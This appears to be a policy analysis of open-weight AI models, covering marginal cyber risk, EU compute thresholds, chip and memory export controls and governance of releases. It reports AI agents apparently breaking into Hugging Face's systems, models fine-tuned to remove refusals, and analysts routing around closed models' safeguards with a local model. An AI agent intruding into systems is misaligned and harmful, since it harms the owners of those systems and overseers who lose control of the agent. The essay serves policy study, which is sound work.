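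Finding and exploiting a software flaw is closer to the single large job. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, Anthropic got the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash to produce a multi-stage attack on known flaws for $20.40, enough for 100 to 300 million tokens. Most were probably input, since an agent reads far more than it writes. If a tenth of 100 million tokens were output, generating them at home would take 5.8 days. Reading the rest at 500 tokens a second would add about two days, or less if the program reused saved results.

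GLM-5.3-Flash is small enough to run on a desktop computer. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that its 320 billion parameters take up 180 gigabytes at 4.5 bits each and fit on a Mac Studio costing about $9,500. The blogger jyn reports about 20 tokens a second with a graphics card that costs roughly $6,000, and argues that what matters is being able to run the model day and night. Someone who owns the machine can leave it trying to break into one target after another at almost no extra cost.

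A home machine five times slower than the hosted services in the Firefox test would take between two and a half and ten days to carry out the attacks. Firefox now gets an update every week, so the slower attacks would come too late for most users. Many companies take much longer to install updates, so a slow computer may still be fast enough to attack them. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) notes that companies often have to test an update first, and that most cyberattacks exploit known flaws that the victim has not yet repaired.

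### Marginal risk

A capable model can be used in a crime without making much difference to it, so analysts try to assess marginal risk, the harm that a release adds. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a way to do this. An analyst describes a specific threat, establishes how much of that harm already happens and how well current defences cope, and then looks for evidence that open models add to it. The analyst also asks how easily defenders could adapt and states the remaining assumptions.

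The biology trial fits this approach well because its control group had internet access, so the result is the difference AI made. PromptSteal would score close to zero, since its developers could have written the commands themselves. In Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025), incident responders said that most attackers still relied on phishing emails and stolen passwords and did not need AI to do damage.

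How much GLM-5.3 added to attackers' ability to exploit Firefox depends on which models they could already use. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its closed model, Mythos Preview, had already built 8 working exploits from 18 Firefox fixes, and GLM-5.3 added nothing new compared with that. But Anthropic had limited Mythos to selected defenders, so the better comparison for an ordinary criminal is with the open-weight models already available. In one of Anthropic's internal tests of exploit-writing, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 per cent of attempts and Mythos in 6 per cent, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never succeeded. This suggests that GLM-5.3 added substantially to what attackers could do, at least those who lack the skill to write an exploit themselves.

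Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reach the same conclusion. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making open-weight rivals look dangerous, but the Firefox result from Epoch AI supports their conclusion. They also say that defenders can use GLM-5.3, and that defenders with early access to Mythos had already found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Attackers with GLM-5.3 can no longer use the flaws that defenders repaired in time. Mozilla could reduce the remaining risk by keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, one of the changes Ament and colleagues recommend. Fasano and colleagues make no claim about whether attackers or defenders gain more overall.

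The main objection to marginal risk, which Wallace and colleagues raised about gpt-oss, is that small additions accumulate. Scores on ExploitBench illustrate how this might happen. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, scored at most 24 per cent in government tests and Kimi K3 reached 32 in July, before GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's score in August. A developer who compares a new model only with the latest competitor sees an increase of perhaps ten points each time, and each release raises the baseline for the next.

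An analyst can avoid this by keeping a fixed baseline, such as the models and tools available at the start of a year, and comparing every later release with it. But this method also has a drawback, because it doesn't account for improvements in defence. A capability that would have been alarming in January may be much less so once software makers have fixed the flaws. Judging both the total danger and how much each release adds to it, as Wallace and colleagues suggest, seems more sensible than relying on either alone.

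### Why so few cases come to light

None of the attacks described here is a confirmed crime committed with a language model on the attacker's own computer. This doesn't rule out such crimes, because misuse of a private copy leaves less evidence than misuse of a hosted model. A company that hosts a model has the user's account, a payment and a record of the conversation. With a private copy, investigators have only the result, such as a phishing email, and can't tell from it which model was used.

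In a case from May 2026, Google discovered that criminals were planning a mass attack on a popular administration tool through a flaw unknown to the tool's makers. The Google Threat Intelligence Group is highly confident that an AI model helped to find the flaw and write the attack, because the script contained textbook formatting, lengthy explanations and an invented severity score. The group does not believe the model was Gemini, but it does not identify another. The criminals could have used another company's closed service or a model downloaded to their own computer.

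If investigators could trace one in every hundred attacks that used a private copy of a model, they would still have about a 5 per cent chance of tracing none of 300 such attacks (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). The true detection rate is unknown and may be lower. Most of the published reports also cover 2025 or early 2026, before GLM-5.3 existed.

Misuse is easier to notice when people share the results. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported in 2023 that offenders were making sexual images of children with image generators they had downloaded and ran offline. It knew this because the offenders shared the images and discussed their methods on forums. A very destructive attack would also attract a thorough investigation, even if nobody could identify the model at first. The lack of recorded cases is therefore fairly good evidence that downloaded language models had not caused a known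 catastrophe by late 2026, but poor evidence of how often people use them for fraud, harassment or minor break-ins.

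## Rules based on training compute and chip exports

Investigators often can't tell which model a criminal used, and nobody can recall a model file once people have copied it. Lawmakers have therefore concentrated on the developers who train models and the companies that sell chips. Both kinds of rules are based on computing power, and MoE models need less of it than dense models of similar ability.

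### Why regulators count operations

Regulators want to identify the most dangerous models before release, when few people have tested them. Training compute is known by then. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* points out that a developer has to reserve processors for a large training run, so it can work out the total compute before the run ends. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) calls compute a useful proxy for ability because models trained with more of it tend to do better on benchmarks.

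The European Union's AI Act sets its main compute threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). Under *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model trained with more than this has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. Systemic risk means the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or from others with an equivalent impact, for example by making biological weapons easier to develop. Under *Recital 111*, the total includes all compute used to improve the model before release, including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission has estimated that reaching the threshold costs tens of millions of euros, which is more than most universities and small companies can spend on one model.

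A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, including by deliberately attacking it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from hackers.

Two American states set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents, and puts the heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold. Neither law exempts open-weight models.

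The EU exempts open-source models from some of its rules. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer of an open-source model doesn't have to write technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model. A developer based outside the EU doesn't need a European representative either. All developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The licence has to be truly free, so Moonshot's requirement that large hosts negotiate a separate agreement might disqualify a model. Once a model counts as a systemic risk, its developer has the same duties as the developer of a closed one.

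Some of those duties are a poor fit for open-weight models. Protecting weights from theft is pointless once anyone can download them. Testing before release matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because the developer can't correct a mistake afterwards. The European Commission acknowledges that the required measures may be harder to carry out after an open release, so developers may need to assess and reduce risks beforehand.

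### What sparse activation does to the total

Engineers estimate training compute with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Two of the six operations are the multiplication and addition that ordinary use also requires. The other four are roughly what it takes to work backwards through the layers and calculate how each parameter should change. Experts that the router skips are not used in either step, so their parameters add nothing to the total.

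DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 37 billion active parameters, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold. A dense model with 671 billion parameters would have needed 6.0 × 10²⁵ operations on the same data, six times the threshold.

That comparison exaggerates the effect, because a dense model that took 18 times as much compute to train would probably also have been better. It is fairer to compare V3 with a dense model of similar ability. Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B is above the threshold, at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations according to an Austrian regulator's estimate in Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. V3, released five months later, is below the threshold because it took less than a tenth as many operations, yet it beat Llama on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests. Better data and training methods probably account for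 part of the saving.

The same mismatch appears in Epoch AI's estimates for later models, listed here in order of their ECI scores:

| Model | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Above the EU's line? | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Closed | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | 126 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | No | 141 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Yes | 142 |
| GLM-4.7 | Open | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | No | 145 |
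| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | No | 146 |
| Grok 4 | Closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | Yes | 147 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | No | 148 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | Yes | 150 |

Kimi K2.5 scores about the same as xAI's Grok 4 and may have needed only 1 per cent as much training compute. All four open-weight models are below the training-compute threshold, although three of them score higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is well above it.

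These estimates predate Kimi K3, but the formula gives a rough idea of where it stands. With 104 billion active parameters, K3 would cross the EU's threshold after 16 trillion training tokens. Epoch AI's figure for Kimi K2.5, which has 32 billion active parameters, implies about 30 trillion tokens. If Moonshot used as many for K3, its training compute would be 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, so K3 is probably above the threshold. To reach the American states' threshold, it would have needed 160 trillion tokens or an enormous amount of reinforcement learning, which seems very unlikely. A sparse design therefore delays when a developer's models cross a fixed threshold, but they will eventually cross it if they keep growing.

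Other techniques produce more ability per counted operation. The recital includes generating synthetic data in a model's training compute but does not mention training the model that generates the data, so a distilled model may get much of its ability from computing that nobody adds to its total. The threshold also excludes the operations that a reasoning model performs while it answers.

### Designation, new thresholds and tests

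The Commission can designate a model that falls below the AI Act's compute threshold as a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, which has 60 members according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The criteria, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*, include the size of the model and its training data, its benchmark results, the tools it can use and the number of people who use it. A large MoE model's parameter count could weigh heavily in favour of designation, though the annex doesn't specify whether it means total or active parameters. The law also presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU, but this is harder to show for open-weight models because people who download weights from Hugging Face don't register with the developer.

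A bigger difficulty is that high-impact capabilities are defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, which open-weight models usually trail by several months. A developer could therefore argue that its model doesn't qualify, even if training compute above the threshold creates a presumption that it does. Yet a model that can write working exploits is just as useful to a criminal when a better one exists. The Commission can also designate a model because of its impact, but it does not appear to have announced any designations so far.

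The Commission could also move the threshold. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and most of the pressure is to raise it. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Bertin Martens of the think tank Bruegel expects hundreds of models to pass it in the next few years and doubts that the Commission can supervise them all, according to UDN's *歐盟AI法規面臨競爭與企業出走壓力 智庫籲重審標準*. Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed even 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

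Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would reduce the workload but would almost certainly exclude Kimi K3. Lowering it to 3 × 10²⁴ would cover DeepSeek-V3, along with many models that pose no unusual danger. A regulator could instead count some share of the inactive parameters, but the right share would depend on the model's design and would change as designs improve.

Capability tests measure what regulators want to know more directly than training compute does, and according to the recital, benchmarks should supplement the threshold. The British and American institutes needed only about a week to assess Kimi K3's hacking skills, which they had because Moonshot offered the model as a service before releasing the weights. The recital also notes that a model's abilities may be better understood once it is on the market, but that is too late for an open-weight release. Compute seems most useful for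 deciding which models to test, and the results could then determine the developer's duties. The threshold for testing could be fairly low, because a week of tests is a much smaller burden than the full rules.

None of these changes would have much effect on people who modify a downloaded model. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a model takes on a developer's obligations only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute. For DeepSeek-V3, a third is 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations. Retraining a model of V3's size on 300 million tokens, about as many as O'Brien and colleagues used in their attack, would take about 6.7 × 10¹⁹ operations, or roughly 1/16,000 of the limit. The high limit spares thousands of harmless adaptations from paperwork, but it also means someone who removes a model's refusals and republishes it has no duties as a developer under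 the Act.

The Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. Days earlier, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had few staff. In late August the Commission asked more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety measures. Arab 48 reports that it was still reviewing the replies in October. The requests do not mean that the Commission had found any violations. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3, have until August 2027 to comply.

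### What chip controls reach

Since October 2022 the American government has required licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, and it has changed the terms several times. The broadest version, issued in January 2025, extended the requirement to the whole world, with exceptions for allies and small orders. It used a measure called total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

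According to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025), most countries outside a group of 18 allies could expect licences for up to 790 million units of computing performance over three years, or about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators. A single buyer in most countries could receive 26.9 million units a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. In May 2025, just before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, but older controls on China stayed in place.

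These controls have the most effect on training. With Chen and colleagues' improved routines, a 36-core server processor can perform roughly 20 trillion operations a second. At that rate, one processor would need about 5,000 years to train DeepSeek-V3, and 10,000 of them would need half a year if they could exchange results fast enough. According to its technical report, DeepSeek trained the model in less than two months on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had modified to meet the export limits of the time.

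A large service also needs accelerators. Even if memory bandwidth were no obstacle, one ordinary processor running DeepSeek-V3 could serve at most about 15 people at 20 tokens a second each, so serving a million people at once would take more than 60,000 processors.

A single user can run an open-weight mixture-of-experts model on ordinary processors and system memory, which the controls on AI chips barely restrict. The controls do cover some graphics cards, including Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card that has needed a licence for export to China since late 2023. But many less powerful cards have enough memory for hybrid inference, even with DeepSeek-V3.

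American officials have started to consider memory as well as arithmetic speed. In December 2024 they restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips built into accelerators. The January 2025 rule required them to check, when reviewing certain chip exports, whether a chip's memory bandwidth exceeded 1,000 gigabytes a second. In April 2025 they required a licence to sell China the H20, an Nvidia chip with modest arithmetic speed but fast memory, which makes it good at generation. They relented a few months later. These measures cover accelerators and their parts but not the memory modules in ordinary computers.

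### Whether published weights defeat the controls

A buyer who can't get accelerators can still download a model that someone else trained on them. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that open releases have shown the limits of a strategy of denying access. Chinese companies kept publishing better models despite the controls, and these made up 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year. Developers have made more than 200,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. The article concludes that export controls can gain time and impose costs but can no longer determine which country leads in AI.

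Download counts are weak evidence of use, and leadership is a separate issue from misuse. The argument is stronger for private users, because once a model is public, a chip rule makes little difference to someone who wants to run a copy at home. Controls aimed at China also don't stop people there from downloading American models such as gpt-oss, and the January 2025 rule's separate limits on exporting weights did not cover open-weight models.

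One argument for keeping the chip export controls is that developers need accelerators to train new models. If a shortage delays a Chinese laboratory by three months, everyone waiting for its weights is delayed too, which gives defenders three more months. Experiments, reinforcement learning and mass use also require accelerators. A government that wanted a large model to read a whole population's messages could not do it with a few thousand desktop computers.

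Kimi K2.5 shows that Chinese developers can make up for some of the chip shortage, partly with sparse designs. How much the controls delay them is hard to tell, because nobody knows how good their models would have been with all the chips they wanted. A lag of four to eight months could mean that the controls work or that they hardly matter. The controls have a clearer purpose when the worry is large-scale surveillance or a race to train the strongest model than when it is one person with a private copy.

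### A rule for ordinary computers

To restrict private use through hardware, a government would have to control memory, for example by requiring a licence for any computer with more than a certain amount of it. The table lists some large or popular open-weight models that would still fit on unlicensed machines, with their sizes at about 4 bits per parameter.

| Licence needed from | Computers covered | Models that still fit on smaller ones |
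|---|---|---|
| 512 gigabytes | The largest Mac Studio, many servers | DeepSeek V4 Flash (160 GB), GLM-5.3-Flash (180 GB) |
| 128 gigabytes | Also small AI desktops and many workstations | gpt-oss-120b (65 GB) |
| 32 gigabytes | Also many gaming PCs and office laptops | gpt-oss-20b (14 GB) |

Even the strictest of these limits would leave people able to run a useful model, and it would require millions of people to get a licence for an ordinary computer. The looser ones would be easy to get around. Buyers can add memory to many computers after purchase or link several machines, as Apple did with four Macs. They can also compress a model, remove some of its experts or read part of the file from disk. Computers sold before the rule would remain in use. Companies also need large amounts of memory for databases, film editing and scientific work unrelated to AI.

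A limit on memory bandwidth would have similar problems. The January 2025 rule's limit of 1,000 gigabytes a second would cover a Mac Studio with the M5 Ultra chip, which reads memory at 1,200, but not a server processor that reads at 461 and can run DeepSeek-V3. To keep DeepSeek V4 Flash below one token a second, the limit would have to be about 7 gigabytes a second, less than a tenth of what a typical desktop can read.

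One practical advantage of such a rule is that a government could start with the three companies that make most of the world's DRAM. But these companies sell millions of units for phones, cars and office computers, and would have to trace individual modules through several resellers. The 2026 memory shortage has probably kept more large models off private machines than any export control.

No government appears to have adopted a rule on ordinary computers to limit private use of AI. The United States once restricted computer exports by general processing speed, and consumer machines soon reached the limit. In 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4 was fast enough to need an export licence for some countries, and Apple advertised it as a supercomputer. A higher limit took effect a few months later.

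## Who decides whether weights are released

Limiting ordinary computers would achieve little, so control over open-weight models has to come from the people who handle the files. The developer decides whether to publish the weights. A website then distributes them, cloud companies run them for paying customers, and businesses build products on them. Any of them can refuse to take part, but only the developer can do so before copies exist. In 2026 the American government briefly restricted access to two closed models but not to published weights, while the Chinese government proposed nearly the opposite.

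### Who can stop what

| Who | At release | Once copies exist |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Can test, delay or withhold the model | Can withhold newer versions, but can't recall old ones |
| File platform, such as Hugging Face | Can refuse to host the files | Can delete its own copy, but not those on other sites and private disks |
| Cloud host | Can decline to offer the model | Can check customers and filter requests, but they can go elsewhere |
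| Business user | Can choose another model | Can protect its own systems, but nobody else's |

A platform loses its influence over the spread of a model's weights soon after a popular release, as the 2023 leak of Meta's Llama weights showed. Newer models are larger, but their size hardly stops them from spreading. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes take about a day and a half to download at 100 megabits a second.

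Cloud hosts have more influence over models like Kimi K3, which most users have to rent, than over models that fit on a laptop. The Manhattan Institute points out that any company with servers can offer published weights, from Amazon and Microsoft to specialists such as Together AI. Some of those companies will be in countries where American rules don't apply.

A business that uses a model can take sensible precautions against its own risk, but it can't limit what anyone else does with the same weights. DoorDash, the delivery company, told a congressional inquiry that it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and checks that nobody has tampered with the files (Uren, 2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*).

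### Weights in American export law

The January 2025 rule that set worldwide quotas for AI chips also added some model weights to the US export control list, as ECCN 4E091. According to King & Spalding, this entry covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Exporting their weights to any country required a licence. Companies based in 18 allied countries could get an exception if they stored the weights securely, and the Commerce Department would normally refuse licences to everyone else. The rule also applied to weights produced abroad on advanced chips made with American technology, even after someone had fine-tuned or quantized them.

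Published weights were exempt from control, however much computing went into them. Closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model were also exempt, because there is little point in controlling a model when a better one is free to download. Each stronger open release could therefore have exempted some closed models too.

The exemption gave developers outside the allied countries an incentive to publish their weights. If they trained a large model on controlled chips, they needed a licence to export the weights privately but not to publish them. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, warned that such countries might turn to open-source development to avoid the restrictions. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, so the strength of this incentive remains unknown.

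In early 2025, Senator Josh Hawley proposed banning the export of models to China and the import of Chinese ones, including published models. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* objected that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would end open access while thieves and middlemen could still get around the rule. The article recommended assessing each model separately and giving only vetted researchers access to the most dangerous ones.

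The government intervened again in June 2026, this time over models that nobody could download. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The department was worried about the models' hacking abilities. It had lifted the controls by early July, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026).

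The directive treated access as an export. This is a bold reading of the law, because users of a hosted model receive its answers but never its weights. If the reading stands, the government can bar foreigners from using a hosted model by sending a letter, but it has no comparable way to bar them from using a published one. In July, CNBC reported that the administration had also begun to decide which companies could use the newest closed models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) adds that a White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases.

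### The dispute in Washington

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the following week the Trump administration accused it of distilling American models. Moonshot denied this, and several AI researchers doubted that the accusation was technically plausible, according to GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026). The White House was reportedly considering adding Chinese AI laboratories to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that companies need a licence to supply with American technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", and the legal site Lawfare also mentions possible liability for companies that host Chinese models.

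Putting Moonshot on the Entity List might not cut off American access to its models, although GZERO Media says it effectively would. The list restricts what people supply to a company, and someone who downloads a published file supplies nothing. A listing would probably do more damage to Moonshot's dealings with American cloud companies.

On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mozilla and Hugging Face, responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The number of signatories later passed 230. The signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They conceded that a developer can't control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They also warned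 that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure.

Anthropic declined to sign, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*, and neither OpenAI nor Google was among the first 25 signatories. The split largely follows the companies' commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Microsoft rents them computers, while Anthropic and OpenAI earn their money from models that only they control.

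Within days, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied that his company had never asked for a ban. He wrote that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because the people who worry him are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He called instead for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

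On 4 August the administration presented guidelines for testing models before release. Makers of the closed models with the strongest hacking abilities would voluntarily submit them to the government, but open models from American companies were exempt (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). Officials still had no agreed policy on Chinese models. Rogin and Frankel, in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*, found that most officials saw a threat but disagreed about what to do.

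By November, officials were looking for ways to discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them. Reuters reported in the Hindustan Times that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed requiring companies to disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. The requirement would apply to Airbnb, whose chief executive had said a year earlier that its customer-service agent relied heavily on Qwen. Airbnb told Reuters that its AI ran overwhelmingly on American models and that it used a few Chinese ones only through approved American providers. The company may have changed its models or just wanted less attention.

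A congressional report released soon afterwards found that Chinese open-weight models were widely used in the American economy. According to Uren, 60 per cent of American token requests on OpenRouter in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token. The report was vaguer about security risks. It warned that ordinary evaluations might miss problems, but Uren points out that this is true of any AI system. The Manhattan Institute takes the risk more seriously and cites tests in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code for certain users. It knows of no public evidence, however, that the Chinese state has planted a backdoor.

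The two Republican committee chairmen behind the report want to stop government agencies and their contractors from using Chinese open-weight models. Reuters had found in September that a government website was using one of these models, from Alibaba, to search proposed regulations.

At the start of December, no federal rule appeared to prevent Americans from publishing, downloading or running open-weight models. The White House told Reuters that it strongly supported such models. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Congress was focused mainly on chips. Lawmakers wanted to use the annual defence bill to tighten export controls, and one proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Democrats had won both chambers in the November elections, but it was unclear what they would do about AI.

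### China's draft controls

Chinese officials had started to worry about their own companies releasing models openly. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, writes that in July the Commerce Ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss options for limiting overseas access to their most advanced models, including a ban on public release. On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies.

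ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the draft covers the weights and core technology of any large model that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten on some measure of performance, use or safety. No Chinese model released so far seems to meet the compute criterion, but Kimi K3 and three others meet the parameter criterion. ChinaTalk notes that counting parameters catches MoE models, whose training compute makes them look weaker than they are. A developer could avoid this criterion, however, by keeping a model just under two trillion parameters.

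Two trillion parameters take up about 1.1 terabytes at 4.5 bits each, more than twice the memory of the largest Mac Studio. The size limit would therefore exempt nearly every model that people run on a single machine at home. The top-ten criterion might cover some smaller models, because a model could qualify through popularity or training efficiency alone.

The draft also differs from the American directive of June. Foreigners could still use a covered model through an app, website or online service, but deploying it on computers abroad would count as an export, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). If the aim is to prevent misuse, the Chinese approach makes more sense, because a company can cut off online access later but can't take back the weights.

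It is unclear how much the draft would restrict open releases. It exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler procedures, such as automatic licensing, for exports involving open-source AI. An interim requirement to register exports of the covered technologies took effect immediately. In August, before the draft came out, Cheung and Wang (2026) wrote in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that they expected Beijing to let companies publish basic models freely, review frontier models for security and keep the most sensitive ones in the country. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, which CNAS published after the draft, describes a potential shift in China's longtime embrace of open-weight models and discusses the implications for AI sovereignty.

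Beijing could hold back the next version of a Chinese model, with serious implications for countries that build on it. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese developers have a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

### Whether a ban could work

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they target the right things, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. The most promising targets are the chips used for training, the closed models that competitors distil, and the developer's decision to publish, all of which come before anyone downloads the model.

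In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open weights would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The answer depends on what the law forbids. A ban on publishing weights would be fairly easy to enforce against large companies, but only those under the government's jurisdiction. Just Security warns that if the United States banned its own developers from publishing weights, users would turn to Chinese models. A ban on hosting would make the largest models much harder to use but have little effect on small ones.

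A ban on business use would be hard to enforce against modified models. Anysphere, for example, built its Composer 2 coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Regulators would have to decide how much retraining turns a Chinese model into an American one, and might need a company's internal records to find out where its model came from. A ban on private possession would be even harder to enforce, because the authorities would have to search people's disks, and it would mostly deter people who had no harmful plans.

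Tridgell and colleagues also ask how a ban would affect digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it relies on. A country without its own developers would lose an alternative to hosted American models, which can become unavailable suddenly, as Anthropic's customers found in June.

### Tests before release

Requiring every sufficiently capable model to pass a safety test would avoid singling out open weights or Chinese companies. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban a terrible idea but says there is no reason to exempt open models from rules on reducing risk. The August guidelines ask for tests only where a company can still repair or withdraw its model, although testing matters more where it can't.

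The exemption has a reasonable defence, since American open models are usually weaker than the best closed ones and testing could burden small developers. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules that penalise open-weight systems would favour closed ones and give up leadership in open models to other countries. Amodei's proposal partly addresses this by limiting tests to sufficiently capable models. Even so, open models might fail more often if testers first removed their refusals, as an attacker would. A rule that looks neutral could then keep many more open models than closed ones off the market, although this would reflect a real difference in risk.

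American tests don't bind Chinese developers, which is a harder problem. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and that the Chinese government would have to agree to it. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too. China's Commerce Ministry cited the risk of non-state groups attacking critical infrastructure as one reason for its draft controls, so the two governments share at least some concerns.

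The signatories of the July letter say that wide access helps defenders, and Hugging Face's experience that month supports them. AI agents from OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and when its team tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests. According to the Manhattan Institute, the team finished the job with GLM-5.2 on its own servers. Amodei doubts that defenders have the same advantage in biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly while a defence takes years to build. One successful investigation in computer security can't settle whether he is right.

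### Power in few hands

Other critics see a greater danger in a few companies or a government deciding who may use advanced AI. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that the effect of government restrictions on innovation and liberty is a bigger risk than the security of open models. The June directive gives this argument some support, because one official letter led to the shutdown of two models for all users, including people the government had no reason to suspect.

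Closed services also keep records. In January 2026 a federal judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to give news organisations 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. The Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* uses the case to show that people who run a model themselves have more control over what happens to their data.

But publishing weights spreads only some of this power, since training and large services still depend on accelerators. A private copy protects its owner from being cut off but gives them little influence over what the leading companies build next. Amodei's main worry about concentrated power is an authoritarian government with the strongest AI, and he thinks it doesn't matter whether that government's models are open.

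R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily. Withholding a model controls the capability as long as nobody else has it. Once an open-weight model offers the same capability, the restriction mostly inconveniences people who obey the rules.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, argues instead that open weights discourage investment in frontier models and that a world dominated by them would end with the state providing AI as public infrastructure. ICLE's *Open Models, Closed Minds* replies that customers will keep paying for better models if they value the improvement, and that if they switch to free ones, the extra quality was not worth its price to them. This is a good answer for ordinary competition, but it is less convincing if a competitor can cheaply copy much of an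 expensive model's ability, since the first developer might then struggle to recover its costs even though customers value the result.

### Releases in return for a safe harbour

The leading American laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting this protection, known as a safe harbour, if the laboratories commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once independent evaluators have judged the risks acceptable. Businesses could then plan around American models instead of waiting for occasional releases.

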